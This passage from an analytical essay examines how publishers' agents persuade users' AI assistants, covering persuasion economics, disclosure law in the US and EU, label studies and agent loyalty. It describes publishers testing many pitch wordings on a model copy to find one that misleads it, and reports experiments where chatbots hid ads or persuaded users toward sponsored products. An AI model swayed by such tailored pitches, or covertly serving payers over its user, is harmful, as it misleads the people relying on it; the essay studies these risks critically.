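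This reasoning doesn't cover claims that nobody can check. Grossman's example is a doctor who calls himself the best ulcer doctor in the world. That claim is too vague to verify, and so is "the clearest guide to savings accounts." He suggests that a warranty can replace the missing proof. A lawyer who charges $1,000 for losing and $10,000 for winning conveys more than one who explains all his past cases. The finance site could promise to make up the difference if its featured account earns less over a year than one it ranked lower. In the savings example, it would owe $75 on a $10,000 deposit, so a site that knew about the falling rate would be unlikely to make that promise.

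### Rivals as a safeguard

The assistant can notice an omission only if it knows what a full account would contain. If it has never come across withdrawal fees, it won't notice when a bank's agent leaves them out. A rival bank's agent could mention them, which is the usual argument for hearing both sides.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined whether competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information when their evidence is verifiable. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker reasons strategically and knows which facts matter and what each party wants. If she lacks this knowledge, competition isn't generally enough to make up for it, though it can be when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

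Gentzkow and Kamenica restate the formal condition in *Competition in Persuasion*: for every possible state of the facts, some party must want it known. If a false picture would lose one bank a customer, and the bank can prove the truth, it will. The assistant can then benefit just by reading the proof, without a theory of the banks' motives.

Two banks meet this condition if only one charges a withdrawal fee. The other bank will mention the fee. If both charge the same fee, neither wants to raise it, and the assistant may hear a long argument about interest rates in which every statement is true but the fee never comes up.

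Comparison sites could all leave out the same product because they all earn money in the same way. Suppose a credit union pays a steady 3 per cent and gives no commission. On $10,000 it would pay the user $300 over a year, against $250 from the rival account and $175 from the featured one. Thirty commission-funded guides may compete over which bank is best, but none has a financial reason to mention the credit union. Their agreement that 2.5 per cent is the best rate available would look like stronger evidence than it is, because they would probably agree on it whether or not an account that pays no commission offered more.

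Some subjects have too few competing publishers to create opposed interests. A guide to savings accounts for people who have just moved to the country, for example, may have no competitor. The assistant must then rely more on its own list of relevant facts. Grossman's monopolist discloses everything without any competitor, but only because his buyers know what to ask.

### Choosing which evidence to produce

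A sender that never lies or hides a result can still choose which evidence to produce. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who decides which tests to order and which witnesses to call, and must then report everything to the judge. The judge knows the prosecutor only wants convictions, and she reasons perfectly. Even so, the prosecutor can get her to convict 60 per cent of defendants when only 30 per cent are guilty.

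The same numbers apply to articles. The assistant starts with a 0.3 probability that an article suits the user and recommends the article once that probability reaches 0.5. The publisher hires a reviewer to check each article, writes the reviewer's pass criteria, and publishes both the criteria and the results. Perfect criteria would pass 30 articles out of 100. The publisher can do better with lenient criteria that pass all 30 suitable articles and also 30 of the 70 unsuitable ones.

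An article that passes now has a probability of exactly 0.5 of being suitable, which is just enough for the assistant to recommend it, so the assistant recommends 60 articles out of 100. The 40 that fail are certainly unsuitable. Any more leniency would push that probability below 0.5, and the assistant would recommend nothing.

The publisher's payoff is 0 when the assistant's probability is below 0.5 and 1 when it is 0.5 or higher. Bayes's rule requires the assistant's probabilities after the review to average out to the prior of 0.3, and the lenient review satisfies this, because 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this is the only restriction. The most a publisher can get is therefore the height, at the prior, of the lowest concave curve that is never below the publisher's payoff. Here that curve rises in a straight line from 0 at probability 0 to 1 at probability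 0.5, so its height at 0.3 is 0.6.

The user gains nothing from the lenient review. If the assistant recommends nothing, it is right about 70 of every 100 articles. With the lenient review, it is right about the 30 suitable articles it recommends and the 40 unsuitable ones it rejects, which is also 70. The table compares this with the other cases.

| What the assistant hears | Articles recommended | Suitable articles among them | Right decisions |
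|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or an agent that always says "yes" | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| The selective agent (90% and 20%) | 41 | 27 | 83 |
| The publisher's lenient review | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| A perfect review | 30 | 30 | 100 |

People who would shut advocacy out can point to the lenient review, which doubles the publisher's recommendations and does nothing for the user. Their opponents can reply that it doesn't harm her either, since an assistant that understands the review and reasons correctly is never worse off on average for having read it. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other form of communication would benefit the sender more. With this prior and threshold, an assistant that reasons correctly will therefore recommend the publisher's articles at most 60 per cent of the time on average. An operator could look for publishers whose articles are recommended more often than that, since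 the assistant is misjudging the evidence in those cases.

The assistant may do better by setting a stricter threshold if publishers will improve their evidence to meet it. Suppose its operator announces that it will recommend only articles with at least a 0.75 probability of being suitable, and keeps to this. The publisher's best review now passes the 30 suitable articles and only 10 unsuitable ones, and the assistant is right about 90 articles out of 100. But the threshold hurts when a publisher won't improve its evidence. The selective agent's "yes" implies a probability of only 0.66, so the assistant would reject it and lose the 13 extra right decisions that this agent provided.

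All of this assumes that the publisher can't hide a result. Kamenica and Gentzkow think this is realistic for clinical trials, which researchers must register before enrolling anyone if they want a major journal to consider the results. They also show that a sender can withhold some results without changing the outcome, if its messages are verifiable and the receiver knows which test it ran. But publishers have no register for the wordings they test on a model.

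Suppose any one wording makes 90 per cent of suitable articles and 20 per cent of unsuitable ones look suitable to the assistant. The publisher tries ten wordings of each pitch on a copy of the model and sends one that works. If the attempts are independent, at least one succeeds for 89 per cent of the unsuitable articles and nearly all of the suitable ones. The probability that an article with a convincing pitch is suitable is then about 0.32, barely above the prior, but an assistant that doesn't know about the discarded wordings will still put it at 0.66. Real wordings overlap, so ten attempts would probably succeed less often than this, but a publisher can make far more than ten.

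The theory doesn't account well for framing, for a related reason. Kamenica (2019) defines persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information, and assumes that the receiver responds rationally. Such a receiver would rank the featured account the same wherever the article mentioned the drop to 1 per cent. The theory describes how an ideal assistant would discount selected evidence, but none of these results covers an assistant that is swayed by the order in which facts appear.

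### Making lies expensive

The results for cheap talk and for verifiable facts are two extremes, and most of what publishers' agents send lies between them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) models the cases in between, where the sender can lie but incurs a penalty for doing so. A false claim that an editor revised the guide on Monday may go unnoticed for weeks. If nobody penalises it, the assistant should treat it as cheap talk, however precise it sounds.

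Hearing from rival agents doesn't remove this problem. Vaccari (2023) considers two equally informed senders with conflicting interests. A decision-maker can rely on them to make the right choice when misreporting would hurt the senders too much to be worthwhile, but may not be able to when they can bear the consequences. For example, two banks' agents might each accuse the other bank of hidden fees without proof, and the assistant would know little more than before.

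Operators are in a good position to deter lying, and Perplexity's threat to lower publishers' trust scores is an attempt to do so. Such a penalty supports honest persuasion only if it depends on whether the claims were false, because a publisher penalized for any advertisement, true or not, has no reason to prefer a true one. The penalty also has to exceed what the publisher gains by lying, which is difficult when a site can close and reopen under another name.

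### Handling the finance site's message

Suppose the site's agent repeats its claims about the forty banks, Monday's revision and the top-ranked rival's neglect of fees, and adds that its guide is the clearest available.

The assistant should first identify the sender and how it makes money. The finance site's commission gives its agent a reason to praise the guide whether or not it suits the user. The agent's record may show that it is more selective than the commission would suggest. If the assistant can't establish who sent the message, it has no record to check and should treat the sender as an agent that always says "yes".

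Next, the assistant should separate the claims it can check from those it can't. It can count the banks, look for Monday's revision and read how the rival ranks accounts. Once it has confirmed a claim, it no longer needs to consider the sender's motive when deciding whether the claim is true. Nobody can verify that the guide is the clearest, so the assistant should give that claim only as much weight as the agent's record justifies. It could also read the guide and judge its clarity for itself.

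The assistant should then check what the site left out, using a list of relevant facts it drew up before reading the pitch. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman with a chart on which one model has the lowest lifetime cost. A wary customer would wonder which other charts he could have shown her. The finance site's pitch omits what the featured account pays after three months. The assistant can ask the site's agent about this, and should treat an evasive reply as bad news because the site must know the answer.

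Finally, the assistant should hear from a rival. It can pass the complaint about fees to the top-ranked guide's agent and ask what that agent would criticise in the finance site's guide. The agent might reply that its own guide lists fees in a separate table, and that the finance site's guide doesn't mention the drop to 1 per cent until its last line. The assistant can quickly check both claims. But if both guides depend on commissions from banks, it should also consult a source that doesn't, such as a public list of credit unions, where it could find the account that pays a steady 3 per cent.

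## The view that the user must be told who paid

An assistant that has gone through those steps knows how the finance site earns its money, but the user doesn't. On a third view, the assistant may still recommend the site's guide, but it has to tell her about the commission.

The user may care about the commission more or less than her assistant does, and it is up to her to decide how much it matters. She also can't see how well the assistant discounted the site's claims, so she can use a note about the commission to decide which recommendation to check more closely.

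Regulators have required this kind of disclosure for decades, but they wrote the rules for people who read the page themselves. Now a machine reads the page and the person reads the machine's answer, so it matters whom each rule treats as the reader. It also matters who received the money. The bank pays the finance site, and Ally pays TIME. Either publisher could pay the assistant's operator for a better place in the assistant's answers, or try to persuade the assistant without paying the operator.

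### American rules and the missing label

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the ban, said in a 1983 policy statement that it looks for a claim, omission or practice likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that affects their choices. An AI model is not a consumer, so misleading one breaks this rule only if a person ends up misled as well.

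The FTC's 2015 Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements applied the rule to advertisements that resemble articles. Such an advertisement can deceive people even if every statement in it is true, because they give more weight to a recommendation they think is independent. The FTC considers the overall impression on readers, and a label they see only after clicking comes too late.

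If an assistant reads Ally's advertisement in TIME and tells its user, without the label, that Ally is the best bank for everyday saving, the user will mistake the advertiser's claim for the assistant's opinion. In its guide for businesses, published with the 2015 statement, the FTC tells advertisers to keep the disclosure attached when others republish an advertisement, for instance in search results or on social media, and holds everyone who helps create or present the advertisement responsible. The FTC wrote this before chatbots answered shopping questions, but an AI answer looks like republication. If so, Travers is only partly right to blame the AI company when Oasy's label disappears, because Oasy and the advertiser would share the blame.

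TIME could reply that it told the user who paid when it told her agent. The law of agency generally treats a person as knowing whatever her agent learned while working for her, and one American court has reasoned similarly about AI. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an article by lawyers at the Irish firm William Fry, describes an August ruling in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity over Perplexity's shopping agent, Comet. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity and held, on the record before it, that the user who directs the agent is the person who accesses Amazon's systems.

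That ruling concerned a statute on computer access, and a court might not extend it to advertising. And the defence helps the user only if her assistant passes the label on. If it doesn't, the law treats her as informed even though she doesn't know that the bank paid.

The FTC's Endorsement Guides, last revised in 2023, cover advertising messages that consumers take for the opinion of someone other than the advertiser. An endorser must clearly and conspicuously disclose any connection to the seller that the audience wouldn't expect and that could affect how much weight people give the message. The 2023 revision defines "clear and conspicuous" as difficult to miss and easy for ordinary consumers to understand, so a disclosure in a file that only software opens would not qualify.

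The finance site has particular reason to take these rules seriously. In 2020 LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products, agreed to pay $350,000 after the FTC alleged that it sold places in rankings it described as objective. If a site discloses its commission on the page people see but omits the disclosure from the copy it serves to machines, even a careful assistant could not pass the disclosure on to the user.

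Search engines are the closest American precedent for a personal assistant, since they also choose what to show. FTC staff wrote to search companies in 2002 about separating paid results from the rest. They wrote again in 2013, to seven general search engines and 17 specialised ones, because advertisements had become harder to distinguish from other results. They asked for visual cues, such as shading or a border, together with a text label. For voice searches, such as a request to find an Italian restaurant, they said the search engine should disclose any paid result aloud, at a volume and pace that ordinary listeners can follow.

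The voice example treats the listener as the reader, no matter how many machines handled the result before she heard it. By the same reasoning, an operator that sold places in its assistant's answers would have to tell her so. But the letters are staff guidance, and they cover payments to the search engine, not persuasion by a publisher's agent.

### Europe's existing rules

Under the European Union's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, a trader may not pay for editorial content that promotes a product unless the content makes this clear to the consumer. The directive treats breaking this rule as unfair in all circumstances. The rule is hard to apply to TIME's Markdown pages, because the consumer sees neither the promotion nor the label. It would be easier to apply to the assistant's answer, which the consumer does see, but nobody paid the assistant's operator.

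Payment can take forms other than cash. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered a magazine feature for which the fashion retailer Peek & Cloppenburg had supplied free photographs. The court ruled that anything of monetary value can count as payment if it has a definite link to the promotion. A publisher that gave an operator free access to its archive in return for more prominent recommendations might therefore count as having paid for them.

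In 2019, EU lawmakers added a second entry, which bans showing results for "a consumer's online search query" without clearly disclosing advertisements and payments for a higher ranking. They explained that the payment can be indirect, such as a higher commission on each sale. It is unclear whether a query typed by an assistant is still the consumer's. The directive's definition of ranking helps the consumer, since it covers the prominence a trader gives to products "irrespective of the technological means used". That seems to include an assistant putting three products in order.

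A current case may settle how far commissions count as payment for placement. *Booking.com faces EU probe over scams and paid listings* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a hotel can rise in Booking.com's search results by paying a higher commission, and that EU officials are looking into whether such listings are unlabelled advertisements. If the officials decide they are, an operator that favours shops that pay higher commissions will find it hard to argue that it takes no money for placement.

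That investigation falls under the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online intermediaries. Article 26 contains the law's fullest rule on disclosing who paid. For every advertisement, a platform must let each recipient see, clearly and in real time, that it is an advertisement, on whose behalf it appears, who paid for it if that is somebody else, and the main criteria for showing it to her.

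The article applies only to online platforms, which store information at their users' request and distribute it to the public. That includes social networks, but generally not magazines that publish their own articles or assistants that answer one person in private. A recipient must be a person or a company, so the assistant can't be one, though the user who sent it might be.

All these rules assume that a human decides what to buy. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, considers whether EU consumer law is "agent-ready". *AI Agents as Enablers of Personalized Law* (2026), by the law professor Christoph Busch, raises the possibility of "agentic disclosures".

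When a retrieval system cuts a page into chunks, it can separate an advertisement's text from the label naming its sponsor. If TIME attached the sponsor's name to every sentence of the advertisement in a separate data field, the assistant could print that name beside any sentence it used. A publisher can't do this alone, because the operator's software has to look for the field and show it to the user.

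### The Digital Fairness Act

On November 11, 2026, the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the first EU rules written for AI agents that buy things. The proposal, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), will become law only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on a text, and they may change or remove any of it.

The Act would repeal the 2005 directive but keep its substance, including the blacklist. As a regulation, it would apply directly in all 27 member states and replace their national versions of the rules. It would also add a chapter on digital practices. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that a breach of any duty in that chapter would be unfair in itself, so a regulator wouldn't have to prove that it distorted consumers' choices.

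Article 3 defines an "automated system", which Legal 500 describes as software that can act and make decisions with legal effects for its user, such as concluding a contract, without needing a human to step in. AI systems count even when a human oversees them. Dolejš writes in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, a report in the Czech trade press, that software stays within the definition even if the user approves every purchase. Dolejš also cites the law firm Bristows, which thinks the definition could cover simple shopping tools that follow fixed rules.

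The definition is based on contracts, so Dots and similar assistants would fall under it when they buy something. A program that only summarises the news probably wouldn't, however much it influenced what its user read or bought.

Article 26 applies to any trader that offers such a system to consumers, so it covers a shop's own assistant as well as an independent one. On first use, the consumer must choose one of three levels of autonomy for the assistant. At the lowest level, the assistant needs her approval for every order. At the middle level, it needs approval only for the kinds of contract she specifies, such as those above €100. At the highest level, it buys without asking. The operator must confirm her choice in a form she can keep, and she can change that choice at any time. Before asking for approval, the assistant must show her basic information, including the price and the seller's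 identity. She keeps her consumer rights at all three levels.

Article 26(4)(b) overrides these settings if the operator receives any payment for proposing a contract or has a conflict of interest involving the merchant. The assistant must then disclose the payment or conflict and get the consumer's confirmation. Suppose the user has chosen the middle level and the assistant finds suitable shoes for €90 at two shops, only one of which pays the operator a commission, of 5 per cent. The assistant may order from the shop that pays no commission at once. Before ordering from the other, it must tell her about the commission and get her approval.

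The William Fry lawyers describe this rule as a duty of loyalty turned into a product specification, which makes autonomy "the privilege of the unconflicted". An assistant funded by commissions has to keep interrupting the user with questions, while one funded by subscriptions can work without them. These interruptions make commissions less attractive to an operator that advertises convenience, so the rule has some effect even if users never read the disclosures.

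Article 27 relaxes the duties to provide information when both sides of a transaction are automated. This makes some sense, since there is no point in showing a buyer's program a notice formatted for human readers. But it leaves the user more dependent on what her own assistant tells her.

The highest fine in the proposal is 6 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, which is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. It would apply when the European Commission itself pursues a widespread infringement. Freshfields' *Navigating the EU's Digital Fairness Act* explains that the Commission would get its powers from the Act together with a revised enforcement regulation, which is also only a proposal. In cases that national authorities bring jointly, the maximum fine would remain at least 4 per cent of turnover in the countries concerned.

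Busch argues that the duty to disclose should stop AI agents from becoming "double agents", which appear to serve the consumer while also serving someone who pays. Dolejš reports this argument and Busch's opinion that the articles on agents are the most innovative part of the proposal. The Commission's impact assessment draws on Busch's work, so he is not a neutral judge. In a collection of expert reactions (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026, *Digitalregeln*), he welcomes the Act for filling gaps left by the Digital Services Act and the EU's AI Act, and calls the rules on shopping agents especially important.

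Other academics, including Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, praise many of the Act's ideas but question its scope, its coherence and how effectively it can protect people. They published on the day the Act was proposed and left its treatment of AI agents for later analysis, so their doubts aren't a judgment of Article 26.

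Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, warns that one of the Act's rules could become the new cookie banner, the consent notice that people click away without reading. Requiring users to confirm paid suggestions carries that risk, whether or not she means that rule. An assistant that orders forty household items a month from shops that pay it commission could send its user forty confirmation requests. The user might read the first few, but by the third week would probably approve them all at a glance.

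These rules will not be binding soon. They would apply 12 months after the Act enters into force, a period the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog considers short for such a broad redesign of websites and apps. According to the timetable in *Digitalregeln*, the whole Act should be binding by 2030 at the latest.

### A publisher who paid the operator nothing

Article 26 doesn't apply to the savings example. The article excludes financial services, so the duty to disclose wouldn't apply even if the assistant opened the account itself. Choosing three free articles also involves no contract. And the finance site's agent lobbied the assistant without paying its operator, so there is no payment or conflict of interest to disclose.

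Moving the example to a shop removes only the first two obstacles. Suppose a shoe shop's agent persuades the assistant that its €90 pair is the best choice, and the operator earns nothing from the sale. According to the William Fry lawyers, the operator's own payment or conflict triggers the duty. A €4.50 commission would have stopped the purchase, but without one, an assistant at the highest level of autonomy could buy the shoes without ever mentioning that the shop had lobbied it.

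Other parts of the Act might apply. Article 10 bans any trader's online interface that is likely "to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. A regulator could argue that a page written to mislead assistants distorts what their users buy, though the shop could answer that no consumer ever saw the page. The proposal also carries over the directive's rules on misleading omissions, which cover hiding the commercial intent of a message. But an agent that introduces itself as the shop's representative doesn't hide that intent from the assistant, and these rules don't clearly require anyone to tell the user.

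| Rule | What triggers the duty to disclose | Does it reach a publisher that lobbied but didn't pay the operator? |
|---|---|---|
| FTC statement on advertising formats (US) | An advertisement that consumers can't recognise | Possibly, if the assistant repeats the pitch as its own view |
| FTC letters to search engines (US) | Payment for a place in the results | No |
| Blacklist entry on disguised advertising (EU) | Payment for editorial content | No, though it may cover a bank's payment to the publisher |
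| Blacklist entry on paid ranking (EU) | Payment for a higher ranking | No |
| Digital Services Act, Article 26 (EU) | An advertisement that an online platform was paid to show | No |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 26 (EU, proposed) | Payment to the operator, or its conflict of interest | No |

Lawmakers tied these disclosure duties to payment for a good reason. A payment leaves a record. Every product page tries to persuade, so an assistant that reported each flattering adjective would overwhelm its user with notices.

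A narrower duty could cover only messages that changed the outcome. The assistant would choose three articles after reading the publisher's message, then choose again without it. If the finance site's guide made the list only the first time, the assistant would tell the user that the site's agent had argued for it. Choosing twice roughly doubles the work, and a model's choices can vary between runs even when the input is the same, so the assistant would need several runs to be confident that the message made the difference. But it would tell the user about persuasion that affected its choice, whether or not anyone had paid for it.

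Governments have faced the same problem with human lobbyists. The EU's Transparency Register lists organisations that try to influence its institutions, even though these organisations don't pay the officials. An operator could keep a similar log of every publisher's agent that contacts the assistant and let the user open it when a recommendation surprises her.

### Do people notice labels?

Disclosure works only if people notice the label and understand it. Experiments on native advertising, which imitates the articles around it, suggest that few do. In *Going Native* (2016), Wojdynski and Evans showed 242 people a sponsored article on a news page, varying the wording and position of the label. Fewer than 8 per cent recognised the article as advertising. Amazeen and Wojdynski reported in 2018 that fewer than one in ten people in a national sample of American adults recognised a sponsored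 news article as advertising.

Wojdynski and Evans found that people recognised an advertisement more often when its label said "advertising" or "sponsored" than when it used a vaguer phrase. A label in the middle or at the bottom of the article also worked better than one at the top, where publishers usually put it. An assistant should therefore disclose the payment in plain words next to the recommendation, not in a notice above the whole answer.

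Better labels still leave many people unaware that they are seeing an advertisement. In a small study of 48 people, published in 2017 as *Blurred Lines*, FTC staff improved the disclosures on real search and native advertisements in line with the agency's own advice. More people then recognised the advertisements, but a substantial share still didn't.

Wojdynski and Evans also found that people who recognise native advertising tend to think worse of it. A publisher, or an operator that sells placement, therefore gains from a label that satisfies the law but goes unnoticed. This is a reason for regulators to test labels on people before accepting them.

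Experiments with AI answers are newer and no more encouraging. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2025), Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that worked personalised product advertisements into its replies and tested it on 179 people. Participants struggled to detect the advertisements and preferred the replies that contained hidden ones. Some tried to change their advertising settings by asking the chatbot instead of clicking on the disclosure. This suggests that, besides labelling advertisements, an assistant should answer truthfully when its user asks who paid.

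Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tested labels more directly in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026). In two experiments with 2,012 participants, people chose a book from a large catalogue through either an ordinary search page or a conversation with an AI model. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better or worse on average. With the search page, 22 per cent of people picked a sponsored book, close to what chance would give. When the model had instructions to persuade, 61 per cent did. Adding a "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce this.

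Choosing a book is a small decision, and people may resist persuasion more when they choose a bank. The model in the experiment was also working for the seller, as an assistant would be if its operator sold its recommendations. A loyal assistant that adds a note about a site's commission is different because it isn't trying to persuade its user to ignore the note. The experiment still counts heavily against the idea that an operator may let its assistant push paid products as long as it labels them.

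Disclosure can make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people guess the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. They exaggerated more when the guessers knew about this incentive than when it was secret. The guessers didn't allow for enough of the exaggeration, and their guesses were worse as a result. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers felt freer to exaggerate once they had given a warning. The advisers also had a strategic reason to exaggerate, because they expected the guessers to mark their figures down. That reason doesn't depend on feelings, so a publisher's agent could learn to make its pitch stronger if assistants always discount labelled pitches.

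Labels can also become too common to be useful. Pachal's figure of 86 per cent of answers comes from a September 2026 count. In the same count, 25.4 per cent of the individual pages that AI services cited when answering shopping questions carried commercial disclosures. The count comes from a source with a commercial interest in the subject, which is a reason to want a second count from someone else.

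The two figures are compatible. If each answer cited seven pages, and a quarter of all cited pages carried a disclosure, about 87 per cent of answers would cite at least one such page by chance alone. So the higher figure doesn't show that AI services seek out commercial pages. Neither figure shows that a payment changed an answer, because a page can give sound advice and still carry affiliate links, which earn its publisher a commission on sales. The count also misses pages whose publishers took money without disclosing it.

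If an assistant put the same warning on every answer that used a commercial source, the warning would appear on 86 per cent of answers, and the user would soon stop noticing it. If it instead put a note on each commercial source, the note would appear on about a quarter of sources, and the user could see which ones to doubt. The assistant should also specify the kind of payment in the note. "This site earns a commission from the bank it ranks first" is much more informative than "may contain sponsored content".

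Some of the problems with human readers disappear when a machine reads the label. The user can tell her assistant once that she wants no recommendation from a site that earns a commission on it, and the assistant can apply that rule consistently to thirty articles. This requires the model to respond properly to a "sponsored" tag, which is a separate question from how people respond to one. Still, it is a reason to require accurate labels even if hardly any people read them.

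### Labels and loyalty

Pachal objects that even if users notice a "sponsored" label, they can't tell from it whether the AI found the best answer for them. If a researcher hired to compare air fryers returned with a recommendation and a note that the manufacturer had paid him, the note wouldn't make him a better researcher. The client would still want to know whether he was working for them or for the manufacturer.

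The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* explains that the common law gives human agents duties of loyalty and rules on conflicts of interest. An estate agent, for example, can't represent both a seller who wants the highest price and a buyer who wants the lowest. The piece argues that AI agents operate under no such constraints and that their choices increasingly follow the interests of the companies that build and deploy them. On this argument, an operator should owe its user loyalty, and a label saying who paid is a poor substitute for that duty.

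Nobody can check an operator's loyalty without knowing who paid it, though Pachal is right that a label doesn't prove loyalty. Suppose an auditor examines 1,000 purchases and finds that the assistant passed over a clearly better product in 180 of them. The auditor can't tell from that total whether the assistant is careless or favours the shops that pay its operator.

Now suppose the operator discloses which 400 of the purchases earned it a commission. The auditor finds that the assistant chose badly in 120 of those 400 (30 per cent) and in 60 of the other 600 (10 per cent). She wouldn't have known about this difference without the payment records. The difference could still have an innocent explanation. For instance, commissions may be common for products that are hard to compare. The auditor can test this by comparing purchases of the same kind of product.

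A single user can't run this audit on her own forty purchases, so a duty to tell her about each payment is not enough. The operator would also have to give a regulator or an independent auditor its payment records, in enough detail to match payments to recommendations. An operator that hid its payments, as an agent does when he takes a secret commission, would defeat both the audit and the label. An assistant that had been misled by a publisher's arguments would pass the audit, because its poor choices would be spread across shops that had paid the operator nothing. To find those choices, the auditor would need a log of which publishers' agents had contacted the assistant and what they had sent.

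## The view that the assistant should bargain for its user

A fourth view is that the assistant should try to get its user better terms than the publisher set, which a log of lobbying does not do. If the finance site's agent asks for a place among the three articles, or the bank behind it wants a customer, the assistant can ask what the user will get in return.

In the savings example, $10,000 earns $175 over a year in the featured account and $300 at the credit union. Better framing can't change how much the user would gain, but an offer can. Suppose the bank pays the finance site $150 for each new account. The assistant could propose that its user open the account if the bank pays her the $150 instead. She would then gain $325 over the year, more than at any other account. An assistant that refused to hear from the bank would have chosen the credit union and left her $25 worse off.

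The finance site would lose from this bargain, because its guide led the assistant to the account but the site earns nothing. If every assistant did the same, the site would have no reason to write guides. Anyone who wants assistants to bargain therefore has to explain how publishers would be paid.

### Who pays for the article?

Hasan (2025), in *AI Agents and the Attention Lemons Problem in Two-Sided Ad Markets*, models what happens to advertising when people send agents to read for them. Advertisers value a view by a person at *v* and a view by an agent at nothing. They know the share of views that comes from agents, *a*, but can't tell which views those are, so they pay *v*(1 − *a*) for each one. If *v* is 1 cent and agents make up 30 per cent of views, the price falls to 0.7 cents. A site with a million views a month then earns $7,000 instead of $10,000.

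The site would not recover the lost revenue by distinguishing agents from people. It could charge the full cent for each human view, but it would have only 700,000 to sell and would still earn $7,000. However, the model assumes that an advertisement shown to an agent is worthless, which TIME's customers evidently doubt.

A user who delegates her reading weighs the time she saves against the drawbacks for herself and has no reason to consider the publisher's loss. Hasan concludes that people delegate more than would be best for users, publishers and AI companies taken together.

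*Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) collects measurements from other firms that support the same conclusion. People used to click the top result in a web search 27 per cent of the time, and click it 11 per cent of the time when AI is part of the search. In mid-2025, Anthropic's crawler fetched 73,000 pages for every visitor it sent to a publisher. The crawler figure is old and may include pages collected for training, so it is weaker evidence about personal assistants.

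AI companies pay some publishers. *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026) describes four arrangements: a fee for each page fetched, a fee for each permitted use, a share of the AI company's revenue, and a direct contract. Direct contracts go mostly to the largest publishing groups, such as News Corp, which reportedly gets more than $250 million over five years from OpenAI. A small site can charge crawlers through Cloudflare, at a minimum of a tenth of a cent per page. A crawler that saves a copy pays once, no matter how many answers later use that copy.

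Hasan proves that a single publisher earns more by charging agents a toll than by blocking them or doing nothing. But the toll may be small. At Cloudflare's minimum, the site in the example would collect $300 for its 300,000 visits from agents, a tenth of what it lost.

Bandara and colleagues propose that an agent should owe whatever its human would owe. A subscriber's assistant would use her subscription, and other assistants would pay nothing for pages that are free to people, up to a limit on how fast they fetch them. This works well for subscriptions but badly for the finance site, because a person who reads a free page still sees the advertisements and may click on them.

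Higher tolls would put the operator's interests in conflict with its user's. If the assistant read thirty savings guides that charged 5 cents each, one question would cost the operator $1.50. A user who asked twenty such questions a month would cost it $30, more than a $20 subscription brings in. The operator would then want its assistant to read only five guides, or the cheapest ones, while the user wants it to read the best ones and probably can't tell that it skipped some. Publishers want high tolls, but they also want the assistant to read their guides and send the user to their pages.

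### Three kinds of offer

Offers differ mainly in who receives the money. A better deal gives the user more value for what she buys, like the 10 per cent discount in OpenAds that ChatGPT is meant to pass on. A payment for attention goes to the user for reading or watching something, whether or not she buys anything. For example, a video maker might pay her 50 cents to watch a trailer. A payment to the operator goes to the company that runs her assistant.

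A shop that sells €90 shoes and can spare €4.50 could cut its price to €85.50, pay the user €4.50 to look at the shoes, or pay the assistant's operator a 5 per cent commission. The discount makes the shoes a better choice for the user. The payment for looking leaves the offer unchanged but compensates her for her time. The commission gives her nothing and gives the operator a reason to prefer that shop.

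A better deal is the easiest to assess, because the assistant can include it in the price and compare. This is harder when the user gives up something other than money. Pasquale and Carter (2025), in *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy*, give the example of a banking app that offers a user a small one-time discount for permission to track what she does in other apps. The user may be right to accept, since her data is worth little by itself. But if enough people accept, the bank has a database worth far more than all the discounts.

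As a starting point for discussion, Pasquale and Carter suggest that regulators require firms to pay users at least 66 per cent of the expected value of their data. If a firm expects to earn $30 from a user's data, it would owe her $19.80. Estimating that value is hard, and Pasquale and Carter expect firms to hire experts to keep the estimate low. An assistant that bargains for one person can't do much about this, because the firm barely needs any one person's data. An operator that bargained for a million users would have more leverage, if those users agreed to act together.

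### Why a payment to the operator is different

The law of agency treats a hidden payment from an outsider to somebody's agent as a secret commission. Section 8.02 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of the common law, bars an agent from acquiring a material benefit from a third party in connection with what he does for his principal. Section 8.06 lets the principal consent if the agent acts in good faith, deals fairly with her and discloses the facts that would reasonably affect her judgment. If he breaks the rule, she can recover the benefit without proving that she got a worse deal.

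This strictness makes sense because it is hard for a user to prove that she got a worse deal. Suppose the bank pays the operator $40 for each account, so the assistant recommends the featured account over the credit union's. The user loses $125 in interest so that the operator can earn $40. She sees only a savings account with a respectable opening rate, and she would have to redo her assistant's research to discover the loss.

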